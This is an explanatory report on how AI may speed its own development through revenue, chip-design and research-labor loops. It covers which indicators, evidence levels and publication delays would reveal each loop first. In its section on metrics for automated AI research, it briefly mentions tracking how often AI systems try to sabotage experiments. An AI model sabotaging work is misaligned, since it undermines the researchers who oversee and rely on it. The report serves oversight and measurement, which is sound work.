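# Which Feedback From AI Into AI Progress Shows Up First in Data: Revenue, Chip Design or Research Labor

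## Three ways AI can speed up its own progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) can contribute to its own improvement. Engineers at Google use AI models to write code that trains the next models and to revise the chips those models will run on, and part of what customers pay for AI goes into building more of it. Each is a feedback loop in which better AI increases an input to AI development, which then produces better AI sooner than otherwise. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1965, in which a machine cleverer than any human designs still better machines and sets off an "intelligence explosion". Writers today usually use the term "recursive self-improvement", but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that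 has fully automated the process.

AI could speed up its own progress through three loops. In the revenue loop, better AI earns more money, which pays for more research and computing power. In the hardware loop, AI helps people design better chips or finish them sooner, and those chips are used to train better AI. In the research-labor loop, AI does part of the coding, experiments and analysis needed to develop new AI. All three loops may be running at once. Outside observers have only company accounts, announcements and test scores to go on, and to work out which loop would show up there first, they need to know which input each loop acts on.

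### What goes into a new model

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Experiment compute is used to test new ideas, and inference compute is used to run existing models for customers or a company's own researchers. Developers also need data and skilled people. Money contributes indirectly, by paying for all of these.

Researchers mainly produce algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that give the same capability for less compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on the usual measure of training error took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, or roughly 2.5 times less each year.

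Better methods and more compute multiply each other. The standard way of combining them appears in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks AI trends:

effective compute = efficiency gain from better methods × training compute

Suppose a company trained last year's model with 100 units of compute. This year it can afford 300, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given capability with half the compute, an efficiency gain of 2. The new model has an effective compute of 2 × 300 = 600, so it should be about as capable as a model trained the old way on 600 units. The revenue and hardware loops raise the amount of compute, through more or better chips, while the research-labor loop mainly raises the efficiency gain.

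Real data do not split so cleanly. The Epoch AI post gives a rough guess that the efficiency factor grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and suggests that much of the growth comes from better training data, on which companies spend billions. Some of the growth also appears only at scale. In one experiment described in the post, a modern Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A company that only bought more chips would therefore appear to have better methods, even if no researcher, human or AI, had had a new idea. This makes the research-labor loop harder to detect, because spending from revenue can raise the same efficiency factor that research would.

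### The loops, link by link

In the revenue loop, sales of a model lead to more spending on compute and staff, which produces the next model. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two ways that new chips raise revenue. A company that doubles its computing power can run twice as many copies of its models, which should bring in almost twice the revenue. It can also train a better model, for which customers will pay more. The article puts growth in the computing power of the leading AI companies at 3 to 4 times a year and growth in their revenue at 4 to 5 times. Those figures are consistent with a working revenue loop, but they would look much the same if investors had paid for the chips and sales had merely followed, so we need to check whether higher sales lead to more spending.

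The revenue loop can run without AI doing any research. A model that only wrote advertising copy could drive it if enough people paid for the model. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "broad" capabilities, which are valuable across the economy, from "narrow" ones, which help optimize AI itself. Narrow gains could strongly drive the research-labor loop while sales barely changed.

In the hardware loop, a model helps design a chip, a factory manufactures it, and a developer trains the next model on it. Google can do most of this in-house, since it designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and trains its Gemini models on them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models then build on the best versions. Google's engineers gave the agent the code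 for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The agent removed some unnecessary bits, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and the change went into an upcoming chip.

The *AlphaEvolve* white paper also reports that synthesis tools, the software that later turns chip-design code into a circuit, independently found the same improvement. The chip would presumably have been no worse without the AI. The model did contribute to the design, but this particular change added little or nothing to the later stages.

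A year later, in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind called the agent a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described an AI-proposed circuit in the new silicon as the latest case of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". The post gives no figure for the circuit's savings and doesn't make clear whether Dean meant the 2025 circuit or a new one.

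In the research-labor loop, a model does research work that leads to better methods, which are then used to build the next model. AlphaEvolve, a Google agent that uses Gemini, completed this loop by speeding up Gemini's own training. Google had it work on a kernel, a small program that carries out a core calculation on a chip, in this case the multiplication of large matrices during training. The agent found a better rule for dividing the matrices into pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also reduced the engineers' work on the kernel to days, from "weeks" according to the announcement or "several months" according to the white paper.

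Most of the 23% gain did not carry over to training as a whole, because the kernel is only one part of it. Cunningham and colleagues account for such losses by giving each link in a loop an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. They multiply these elasticities to get the strength of the loop. If 1% better methods raise a model's capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability raises the output of new methods by 0.4%, the strength of the loop is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Because the elasticities are multiplied, one weak link can make the whole loop weak even when the others are strong.

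### Where to draw the lines

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, divides the subject differently, into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and everything else that is not hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips, and also mine the raw materials and build the factories.

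They expect AI to automate software first because the work is entirely virtual, results come sooner than with chips, and AI companies can generate the training data themselves and have direct access to their own workflows. Chip technology should follow later because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at firms outside the AI industry, the tasks vary more, and experiments have to happen in the physical world. Chip production should come last because it depends on robotics.

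Their software loop is roughly the research-labor loop, and their chip technology loop is the hardware loop, which here includes research on the machines that make chips. The robot-built factories don't match any of the loops of interest to an observer today.

Forethought sorts loops by the work that AI takes over from people, so its list leaves out money, which lets a company hire more researchers or order more chips whoever does the thinking. 80,000 Hours instead combines money and chips in one hardware loop, where chips earn revenue and revenue buys chips. Both choices make sense for forecasting an intelligence explosion, but they are less convenient for detecting the loops in data. Sales appear in company accounts but AI-designed circuits do not, and either can grow without the other, so it helps to keep the revenue loop and the hardware loop separate.

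AI-written code that makes existing chips run faster counts as research labor, and AI-made changes to the chip itself count as hardware. The Gemini kernel is therefore research labor, even though it allows more training on the same machines, as a better chip would. So is another AlphaEvolve product, a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The TPU circuit is hardware. The distinction depends on what the AI changed because that determines how soon anyone benefits. A company can load new code onto machines it already owns, but a new circuit must be manufactured first.

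### A loop can run without making progress accelerate

With the 1% saving, a training run that took 100 days now takes 99. Later runs of that size also take 99 days, unless somebody uses the spare day or the better model to find another saving. The loop has made progress slightly faster, but progress is not continuing to accelerate.

The difference is easier to see with larger, invented numbers. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop without help from AI, and that AI first speeds up the work by a factor of 1.2. The table shows how many months each model takes under different assumptions about what happens next.

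| Model | No AI help | AI help stays at 1.2× | AI help grows 1.2× with each model | AI help grows 1.2×, and each model is 1.2× harder than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 12 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Third | 12 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Fourth | 12 | 10 | 5.8 | 10 |
| Total | 48 | 40 | 31 | 40 |

After the first model, nobody could tell the different kinds of help apart. By the fourth, growing help at constant difficulty is distinguishable, but constant help at constant difficulty and growing help at growing difficulty still take the same number of months. Telling those two apart would require knowing how long the work would have taken without AI, which no one observes. Where difficulty grows, the fourth model would have taken almost 21 months without AI. AI help compounds in that case, but rising difficulty cancels the entire gain.

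So acceleration depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, measure this with *r*, the number of times output doubles when total input so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Suppose 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output, 2 units, goes back in, so input grows by 1%. Once input reaches 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40. If output has reached 50, growth rises to 1.25%. If it has reached only 30, growth falls to 0.75%, even though output still feeds back into input.

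For software, they cite an estimate of *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that the loop would accelerate progress by itself at about 50%. For chip technology, they settle on an *r* of perhaps 4 and a chance of about 65%. The historical record supports the higher *r*. According to the 80,000 Hours article, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, or about 4 doublings of input against 20 of output. These estimates don't show that the hardware loop will appear first. They assume that AI already does all the relevant research and leave out human obstacles such as regulation, so a loop with a high *r* may still have little effect today.

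Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the research-labor loop is now. They add its strength to the direct effect of existing methods on the discovery of new ones. If that direct effect were 0.5, the loop of strength 0.2 from the earlier example would bring the total to 0.7. When the total is below 1, new improvements grow more slowly than the stock they add to, and the growth rate falls unless people or chips keep increasing. Using real data, they calculate that the total passes 1 if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks, raises the productivity of AI research and development by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on what AI engineers report about their own gains. If it is correct, the loop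 is already operating and getting stronger, but it could not yet keep progress accelerating with staff and compute held fixed. Companies keep adding both, however, and that alone may accelerate progress.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concludes that a steep benchmark curve is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI improvements are compounding. Burtsev's ratio divides the gain that a better AI model returns to research, after losses along the way, by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements compound when the ratio is above 1. In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, the ratio does not depend on the amount of compute, money or staff, so a rich company can advance very fast without compounding. (The model treats that spending as coming from outside. If AI sales pay for it, the revenue loop is at work, but the ratio does not include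 it.) Conversely, just above the threshold, compounding starts so slowly that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary acceleration. Burtsev proposes estimating the returned gain and the growing difficulty separately, over several generations of AI models.

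## Deciding what counts as evidence of a loop

Companies do not publish either of the quantities that Burtsev wants to estimate, so outsiders rely on indicators, meaning obtainable numbers that should change if a loop is operating. The same indicator can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Google's announcement that AI simplified a TPU circuit is good evidence that AI is used in chip design, poor evidence that the chips got better, and almost no evidence that Gemini improved any sooner.

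### Three levels of evidence

We can sort claims about a loop into three levels. At level 1, people use AI on the input (money, chips or research). At level 2, the input grows or improves faster than its baseline, the rate at which it would have changed without the loop. At level 3, AI progress itself is faster, and someone can trace the gain to that input. Only level 3 fully matches the definition of a feedback loop.

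| | Revenue loop | Hardware loop | Research-labor loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: people use AI on the input | Customers pay a developer for its model | An AI agent proposes a change to a circuit, and the designers accept it | Engineers hand coding tasks to AI agents |
| Level 2: the input beats its baseline | Sales pay for chips or staff that investors would not have funded | A chip design is ready for the factory months earlier than the same team would have managed without AI | Researchers complete more useful experiments than they would have with the same chips and no AI |
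| Level 3: progress is faster, and the gain traces to the input | A better model arrives sooner because of compute that sales paid for | A better model arrives sooner because it trained on the improved chip | Models improve faster, and growth in compute and staff cannot explain it |

Research labor has some published evidence at every level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short code snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then moving to agents that write and edit code on their own, sometimes whole files. This is level 1 evidence. It shows who does the work, but not whether the company got further than it would have without the agents.

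OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some of the evidence needed for level 2. The number of experiments per active experimenter rose as use of Codex, the company's coding agent, increased, and in August 2026 it reached its highest level since the series began in January 2025. But OpenAI adds that its available compute also grew significantly, and people with more chips would run more experiments anyway, so the record alone does not show a rise above the baseline.

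METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to level 3. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis.

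The choice of level can change which loop came first. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve covered both the TPU circuit and the faster kernel for training Gemini, so the hardware and research-labor loops tie at level 1. Research labor is ahead at level 2, because the kernel gained speed that engineers had not found, while ordinary synthesis tools found the circuit improvement anyway. The kernel also provides slight evidence at level 3, because it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, though nobody outside the company could have noticed the effect on the pace of new models.

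The revenue loop does best at the lower levels. Customers were already paying for chatbots in 2023, when engineers at AI companies were still copying out snippets of code. A company can also measure its sales and spending in the same unit, which makes level 2 at least approachable. The revenue loop does worse at level 3, because there is no obvious counterpart to METR's assessment that traces a model's improvement to money from customers. People who agree on all these facts could therefore still disagree about which loop showed up first if they require different levels of evidence.

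Waiting for level 3 takes time. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, proposed a warning sign for AI companies that is close to level 3. A company triggers it by making three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, plausibly because of AI. For example, a company that used to halve the compute needed for a given capability every year would normally cut that compute by a factor of 2.8 in 18 months. To trigger the warning, it would have to cut it by a factor of 8.

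Davidson chose such a long window so that a lucky run of discoveries would be less likely to meet the threshold. Davidson accepts a shorter window, a year's progress in six months, if AI is highly likely to be the cause and not merely a plausible one. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration, as Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has the same two parts and also requires only a plausible link to AI. That is a reasonable standard for a warning, but it is weaker than tracing the gain to AI.

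### Choosing an indicator

An indicator can change too late, appear too rarely or fluctuate too much to be useful. Its publisher may have a reason to skew it, and something other than the loop may be causing it to change.

Indicators of a loop differ in timing mainly by whether they measure what AI could do or what people have already used it for. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University. It treats benchmarks as possible leading indicators, because a model can do a task before anyone relies on it for that task. Information about actual use inside companies comes later. Hiring may change last, since a company could sideline its researchers well before it changed how many it employed.

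Observers need a regular series of published results to work out a baseline, but AI companies typically announce benchmark scores when they release a model. In Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests that companies publish their highest internal score on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months. Otherwise, a company could have a much stronger model without disclosing it. A fixed schedule would also cover uneventful quarters, which observers need in order to tell what is normal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that companies' current disclosures of how much of their research they have handed to AI are voluntary, sporadic and based on their own measures.

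Staff surveys are noisy evidence. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, thought the company's survey of how staff used its models provided little evidence about overall risk. The reviewers objected to the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the framing, and cited earlier METR research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Careful analysis of test scores can be noisy too. Lorica notes that METR's later estimate of a doubling ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and the low end is barely an acceleration.

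Companies can benefit from reporting either high or low numbers. Toner and colleagues point out that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that a company might instead understate how much it has automated for fear of government intervention. Anthropic had both incentives in autumn 2026. It was about to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), while public debate was turning to whether AI companies should slow down.

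In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR has less at stake than Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies do give it access to their models. A number isn't wrong just because its publisher benefits from it, but one that goes against its publisher's interest deserves more weight.

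Ruling out other causes is usually the hardest test to pass. OpenAI offers a good small example of how to try. Its researchers were posting fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help. Agents might have been answering the questions instead, or people might have moved to another channel. OpenAI considered the second possibility and found no sign that the questions had gone to another channel run by people. The fall in questions still remains at level 1 or 2, because fewer requests for help do not necessarily mean faster research.

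### What Chan and colleagues propose to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Four of them concern only oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten bear on how much of the research AI does, and these are the most useful for detecting a loop:

| Metric | What it measures | Who could collect it | What else could move it |
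|---|---|---|---|
| R&D evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as replicating research papers | Companies or outside testers | Test material leaking into training data; changes in the test setup |
| Controlled comparisons | How people, AI, and people with AI perform on the same tasks | Companies or outside researchers, at considerable cost | Participants' skill; choice of tasks |
| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Companies; outsiders can make partial estimates | Better data; larger training runs |
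| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of the time AI saves | Companies, perhaps with a survey designed by outsiders | Novelty; rising expectations |
| Time allocation | Time spent on research tasks and on directing or checking AI | Companies, with tracking software | New company priorities |
| Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; outsiders can find some of it on LinkedIn | Funding cycles; the labor market |
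| Compute distribution | How compute divides among training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Companies; outsiders can estimate it roughly from spending | Customer demand; more efficient models |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | Companies | Bigger training runs; chip prices |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run | Companies, by surveying the researchers involved | Researchers' wish to play down AI's part |
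| Permission lists | What AI systems may do, and with how much human approval | Companies | Formal rules that differ from actual practice |

They class the evaluations and the controlled comparisons as leading indicators. Many of the other metrics lag, because they record automation that has already happened. Headcount can even be misleading, because it may rise as research is automated. AI that helps researchers makes each of them more valuable, so a company may hire more of them until it no longer needs any.

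Capital share is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = R&D spending on compute ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else, for a capital share of 60%. The next year it spends $12 billion on compute and still $4 billion on the rest, and the share rises to 75%. AI agents, which run on compute, may have taken over work that the company would otherwise have hired people to do, or it may just have paid for a bigger training run. Data on how the company divided its compute among different uses could help to separate these cases. If the extra $6 billion went on internal agents, automation is the better explanation, especially if that use grew faster than use by customers.

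These two metrics also come closest to measuring the revenue loop, but neither records where the money came from. A capital share of 75% looks the same whether customers or investors supplied the extra billions. None of the 14 metrics is about chip design, although Toner and colleagues count better hardware as part of AI R&D and include chip design among the engineering skills that benchmarks could test. A good score on such a benchmark would be an early sign of what AI could do for chips, but it would not even reach level 1 until a design team used the model.

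Compute efficiency is the metric closest to level 3 because it measures progress directly. But it doesn't identify the cause of that progress. A company can also improve its efficiency just by training bigger models, as Epoch AI's Transformer example illustrated.

The evidence also depends on how capability is measured. One way to track efficiency is to measure the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, a measure of error. But as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss from pretraining, the first stage of training, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If AI agents mainly improved reinforcement learning, an efficiency series based on pretraining loss would not show those gains.

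Companies would have to collect most of this data themselves, and outsiders would struggle to check it. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting the sensitive metrics, including the compute distribution, confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra doubts that totals would hide much, because there are so few companies that people could guess whose numbers were whose. In 2026 Anthropic published some of its own data in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much R&D AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute. At least one of these measures includes an earlier figure for comparison. Pistillo and colleagues note that the share of R&D work led by AI under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.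 Six months is a short period for establishing a baseline, so doing so will depend largely on whether Anthropic keeps publishing the numbers.

### Why experts disagree about the same numbers

Even regular, honest reporting would leave much unknown. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in levels, from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. Full automation requires AI to reach the top level, so the most relevant test results might arrive only shortly before it happened. As a partial workaround, they suggest tracking how quickly AI moves from one level to the next.

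The workshop participants with strong views fell roughly into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very high levels of automation, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about how research works. If automating some tasks speeds up the automation of the rest, progress can compound, unless further improvements become too hard to find. If a few tasks are hard to automate, they limit overall progress however fast the rest become. And if automation keeps creating new work that only people can do, progress may be very fast with people still central to it.

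If a company reports that AI now handles twice as many research tasks as last year, someone who expects compounding will conclude that the remaining tasks will fall faster. Someone who expects bottlenecks will reply that companies automate the easy, well-specified tasks first, so the increase mainly shows how quickly they are running out of those. Toner and colleagues give an example involving a weakness instead of a gain. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one side took as a sign of limited general intelligence and the other as a problem with the software tools that would soon go away. Because each side can explain why contrary evidence is temporary, Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument in advance.

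A dispute about Anthropic's Mythos model comes from a similar difference. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, responds to Anthropic's figures for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies how much a researcher gets done in a given time. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research guessed that making researchers about 5 times faster would be enough, which would put the observed 4-fold uplift most of the way there. (This comparison assumes that "productivity" means roughly how fast people work, which Redwood Research itself was unsure about.) Measuring uplift more precisely would not resolve the dispute, because the two sides disagree about how uplift converts into progress.

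It would help if people recorded their predictions before the data came out. Cotra recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions about the next six months, year and five years. Mogensen and Stockton say the appeal is being able to record the worldview behind each prediction and check later who was right. Forecasters can still explain away wrong predictions, but the record lets others see when they do.

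### Two indicators put to the test

The share of code written by AI and quarterly revenue are two of the most quoted numbers about AI companies. Here is how they do on the five tests:

| Test | Share of code written by AI | Quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| How soon it moves | Soon after a better coding model arrives | Soon after customers start paying for a better model |
| How often it appears | Whenever a company chooses to mention it | Every quarter for listed companies, irregularly for private ones |
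| How noisy it is | Steady within a company, but companies may count differently | Fairly steady, apart from large contracts |
| What the publisher gains | A high number advertises coding products, but may alarm regulators | A high number attracts investors |
| What else could move it | More low-value code; a new definition | Prices, marketing, new customers |

Both measures move early and are weak at level 3 because each responds directly to better AI, at the start of its loop, whether or not the rest of the loop works. A better coding model will write more of a company's code even if that code contributes nothing to better AI. A better model will also sell more even if none of the money goes into research. A rise in either measure alongside AI capabilities is therefore no evidence that the code or the revenue helped to improve AI.

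A team that writes 10,000 lines of code a month by hand might adopt an AI agent that adds 90,000 lines of tests, charts and one-off scripts nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the people still write their 10,000 lines, and the research may have sped up a lot or hardly at all. OpenAI similarly calls the amount of code its researchers produce easy to gather and hard to interpret. AI's share of code also can't rise above 100%. It has already passed 90% at Anthropic, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that measures of this kind are already saturated or soon will be.

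Cotra would prefer to know what fraction of code changes AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. As long as people have to read every change, their reading speed limits how much the agents can contribute, so this fraction better measures how much of the process runs without people. It is still level 1 evidence. A company could get level 2 evidence by running a randomized trial that gave AI tools to only some researchers and comparing how much useful work each group finished.

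Revenue is a better measure than code share in most respects, since accountants have rules for it and companies report it in dollars. But suppose a developer releases a better model every year, and its revenue doubles after each release. This could happen because of a strong revenue loop, but it could also happen if investors paid for all the training and the company saved every dollar from customers. To tell these apart, an observer needs to know what the company would have spent if sales had been lower, which can't be determined from its reported revenue.

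## Estimating how long each loop takes to become visible

Even a well-chosen indicator lags behind its loop. The detection delay is the time between a loop beginning to work and outside data being able to show it. Three waits contribute to it:

- Working time: AI's contribution has to pass through the loop. Nobody can train a model on a better circuit until a factory has made the chip.
- Publication time: someone has to release the number.
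- Confirmation time: enough numbers have to accumulate for observers to tell a real change from ordinary fluctuation.

Suppose AI agents begin improving a company's training methods in January, and the first model to benefit comes out in July. The company publishes its test scores the same day, so the working time is six months and the publication time is zero. If observers then need eight more months of releases to be confident that progress is faster, the detection delay is 14 months.

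### Working time

The research-labor loop has the fewest steps. Davidson and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, and that fine-tuning and other improvements to an existing model take much less time. Engineers can install faster code, such as AlphaEvolve's kernel, before the next training run starts.

The company may then use the new model internally before selling it, sometimes for many months, and the loop can keep running during that time. A company that trains a model in three months and keeps it in-house for six has time to train two more generations with its help before customers see the first.

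The hardware loop has many more steps. Designers finish the chip and send the design to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes samples, engineers test them, and volume production follows. Davidson and colleagues note that a factory can begin printing a new design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to a developer with a large stock of old ones. They estimated that printing as many chips as already existed would take about 12 months, because NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling roughly every 12 months. The chips for one large training run could be ready sooner if developers devoted a larger share of the supply to training.

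That estimate leaves out the design work before tape-out and most of the testing after it. Both vary widely between chips, so the timeline below assumes round figures of 3 to 24 months from AI's contribution to tape-out and 9 to 12 months from tape-out to volume production. The low end of the design range is for a late edit to a nearly finished chip, like the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified. If that was the circuit Jeff Dean described in new silicon about a year after the announcement, about a year from edit to finished chip is plausible, even for a company that designs its own chips.

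The slow step in the revenue loop is turning money into computing power. A developer can rent spare capacity, perhaps within weeks of signing a contract. If there is none, the developer has to wait for someone to build a data center and connect it to power.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a wider range of just over a year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch AI's data. The quickest builders aim for the low end. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI was targeting 12 months for Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear plant.

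Developers can start using a data center before the whole site is finished. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater would open in March 2026 and the last by September 2027, so developers could train models in the earliest buildings for 18 months before the site was complete.

Other sources give much longer times. According to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, the building shell alone takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, and the average wait for grid power is four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The sources differ partly because they start counting at different points. Epoch AI starts when satellite images or permits first show work on the site. The wait for power starts when the developer asks the utility for a connection, which may be long before anyone clears the land.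 Counting from the start of site work therefore tends to date the spending decision too late.

The end of construction is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. It postpones the date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some counting from when the site first draws power and others from when the computers come online. These dates can place a data center's opening in the correct half of a year, but they can't show that it opened just after a jump in sales.

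The table lists each loop's links in order. Each total is a range from the sum of the shortest times to the sum of the longest, so most real cases should fall in between.

| Loop and link | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Research-labor loop** | | |
| Train a model with the new method | 3 | Davidson and colleagues; less for fine-tuning |
| Use it internally before release | 0–6 | Assumption |
| Total | 3–9 | |
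| **Revenue loop** | | |
| Customers start paying for a better model | 1–3 | Assumption |
| Developer signs a compute contract | 1–6 | Assumption |
| Capacity becomes available | 0–24 | None if capacity is spare; up to two years for the largest new sites, from Epoch AI |
| Train the next model | 3 | Davidson and colleagues |
| Use it internally before release | 0–6 | Assumption |
| Total | 5–42 | |
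| **Hardware loop** | | |
| Finish the design after AI contributes | 3–24 | Assumption |
| Go from tape-out to volume production | 9–12 | Assumption |
| Make enough chips to matter | 3–12 | Upper figure from Davidson and colleagues; lower figure assumed |
| Install them | 1–5 | Upper figure from Epoch AI, for a new building; lower figure assumed |
| Train a model on them | 3 | Davidson and colleagues |
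| Use it internally before release | 0–6 | Assumption |
| Total | 19–62 | |

The longest total for the revenue loop is more than eight times the shortest because the time depends heavily on whether capacity is available to rent. The loop can be nearly as quick as the research-labor loop if there is spare capacity, but it can take as long as the hardware loop if the developer has to wait for a new site.

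These timelines stop at the first better model, but extra compute goes on having effects after that. Researchers also use it for experiments, which lead to better methods later. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this second effect. In their model, the growth rate of algorithmic progress eventually settles at

growth rate of methods = (λ / β) × growth rate of experiment compute

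Here λ measures how strongly extra experiment compute speeds up the discovery of better methods, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. When the growth rate of compute changes, the rate at which methods improve takes time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment "on the order of months".

Their equations imply that, for small changes, the half-life in years is roughly 0.69 / (λ × g), where g is the continuous growth rate of experiment compute. If λ is 1 and experiment compute grows 3.5-fold a year (g ≈ 1.25), the half-life is about 6.6 months. Half of the eventual speed-up in methods would appear in that time, and three quarters after about 13 months. If λ were 0.5, both times would double.

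The model assumes that compute is the only input limiting research, so it suits loops that work by supplying more compute. It provides no information about the research-labor loop, because extra labor from AI would have no effect in the model.

### When money arrives before sales

The revenue timeline begins when customers pay for a better model, though investors may pay for the compute before then because they expect those customers to come.

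Suppose a developer has sales of $10 billion a year, expects them to double every year, and needs to spend half of its sales on compute. It needs $5 billion of compute this year and $20 billion in two years. If a data center takes two years to build, the developer has to order the $20 billion of compute now, at twice its current annual sales. It can do that only if investors or lenders believe the forecast. Real sites can cost even more. Epoch AI's introduction to its data-center hub estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, more than four times this developer's current annual sales.

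The accounts of such a company would show spending rising first and sales rising two years later. The revenue loop could still be operating, partly through expectations, if a better model convinced investors that sales would grow and they provided money early. The wait between sales and funding would then be negative, though construction would take just as long. An observer who looked only for sales rising before spending might miss the loop.

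General enthusiasm for AI would produce the same pattern, since investors might have funded the data center whether or not the latest model was any good. Unexpected sales results are more informative. If sales come in well above the forecasts and the developer then orders more compute than it had planned, the old forecasts can't explain the extra order. If the expected sales never come, the developer may still use the data center to train better models, but investors will have paid for them, so the revenue loop will not have closed.

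### Publication time

Revenue has the most predictable publication time, at least for companies listed on a US stock exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to file a report for each of the first three quarters of the financial year. Large companies have 40 days after the quarter ends to file it, and the smallest have 45. The figures in these quarterly reports are unaudited. The annual report is due 60 to 90 days after the financial year ends, depending on the company's size. A sale may therefore take from 40 to about 130 days to show up in a large company's quarterly report, depending on whether it was made on the last day of the quarter or the first.

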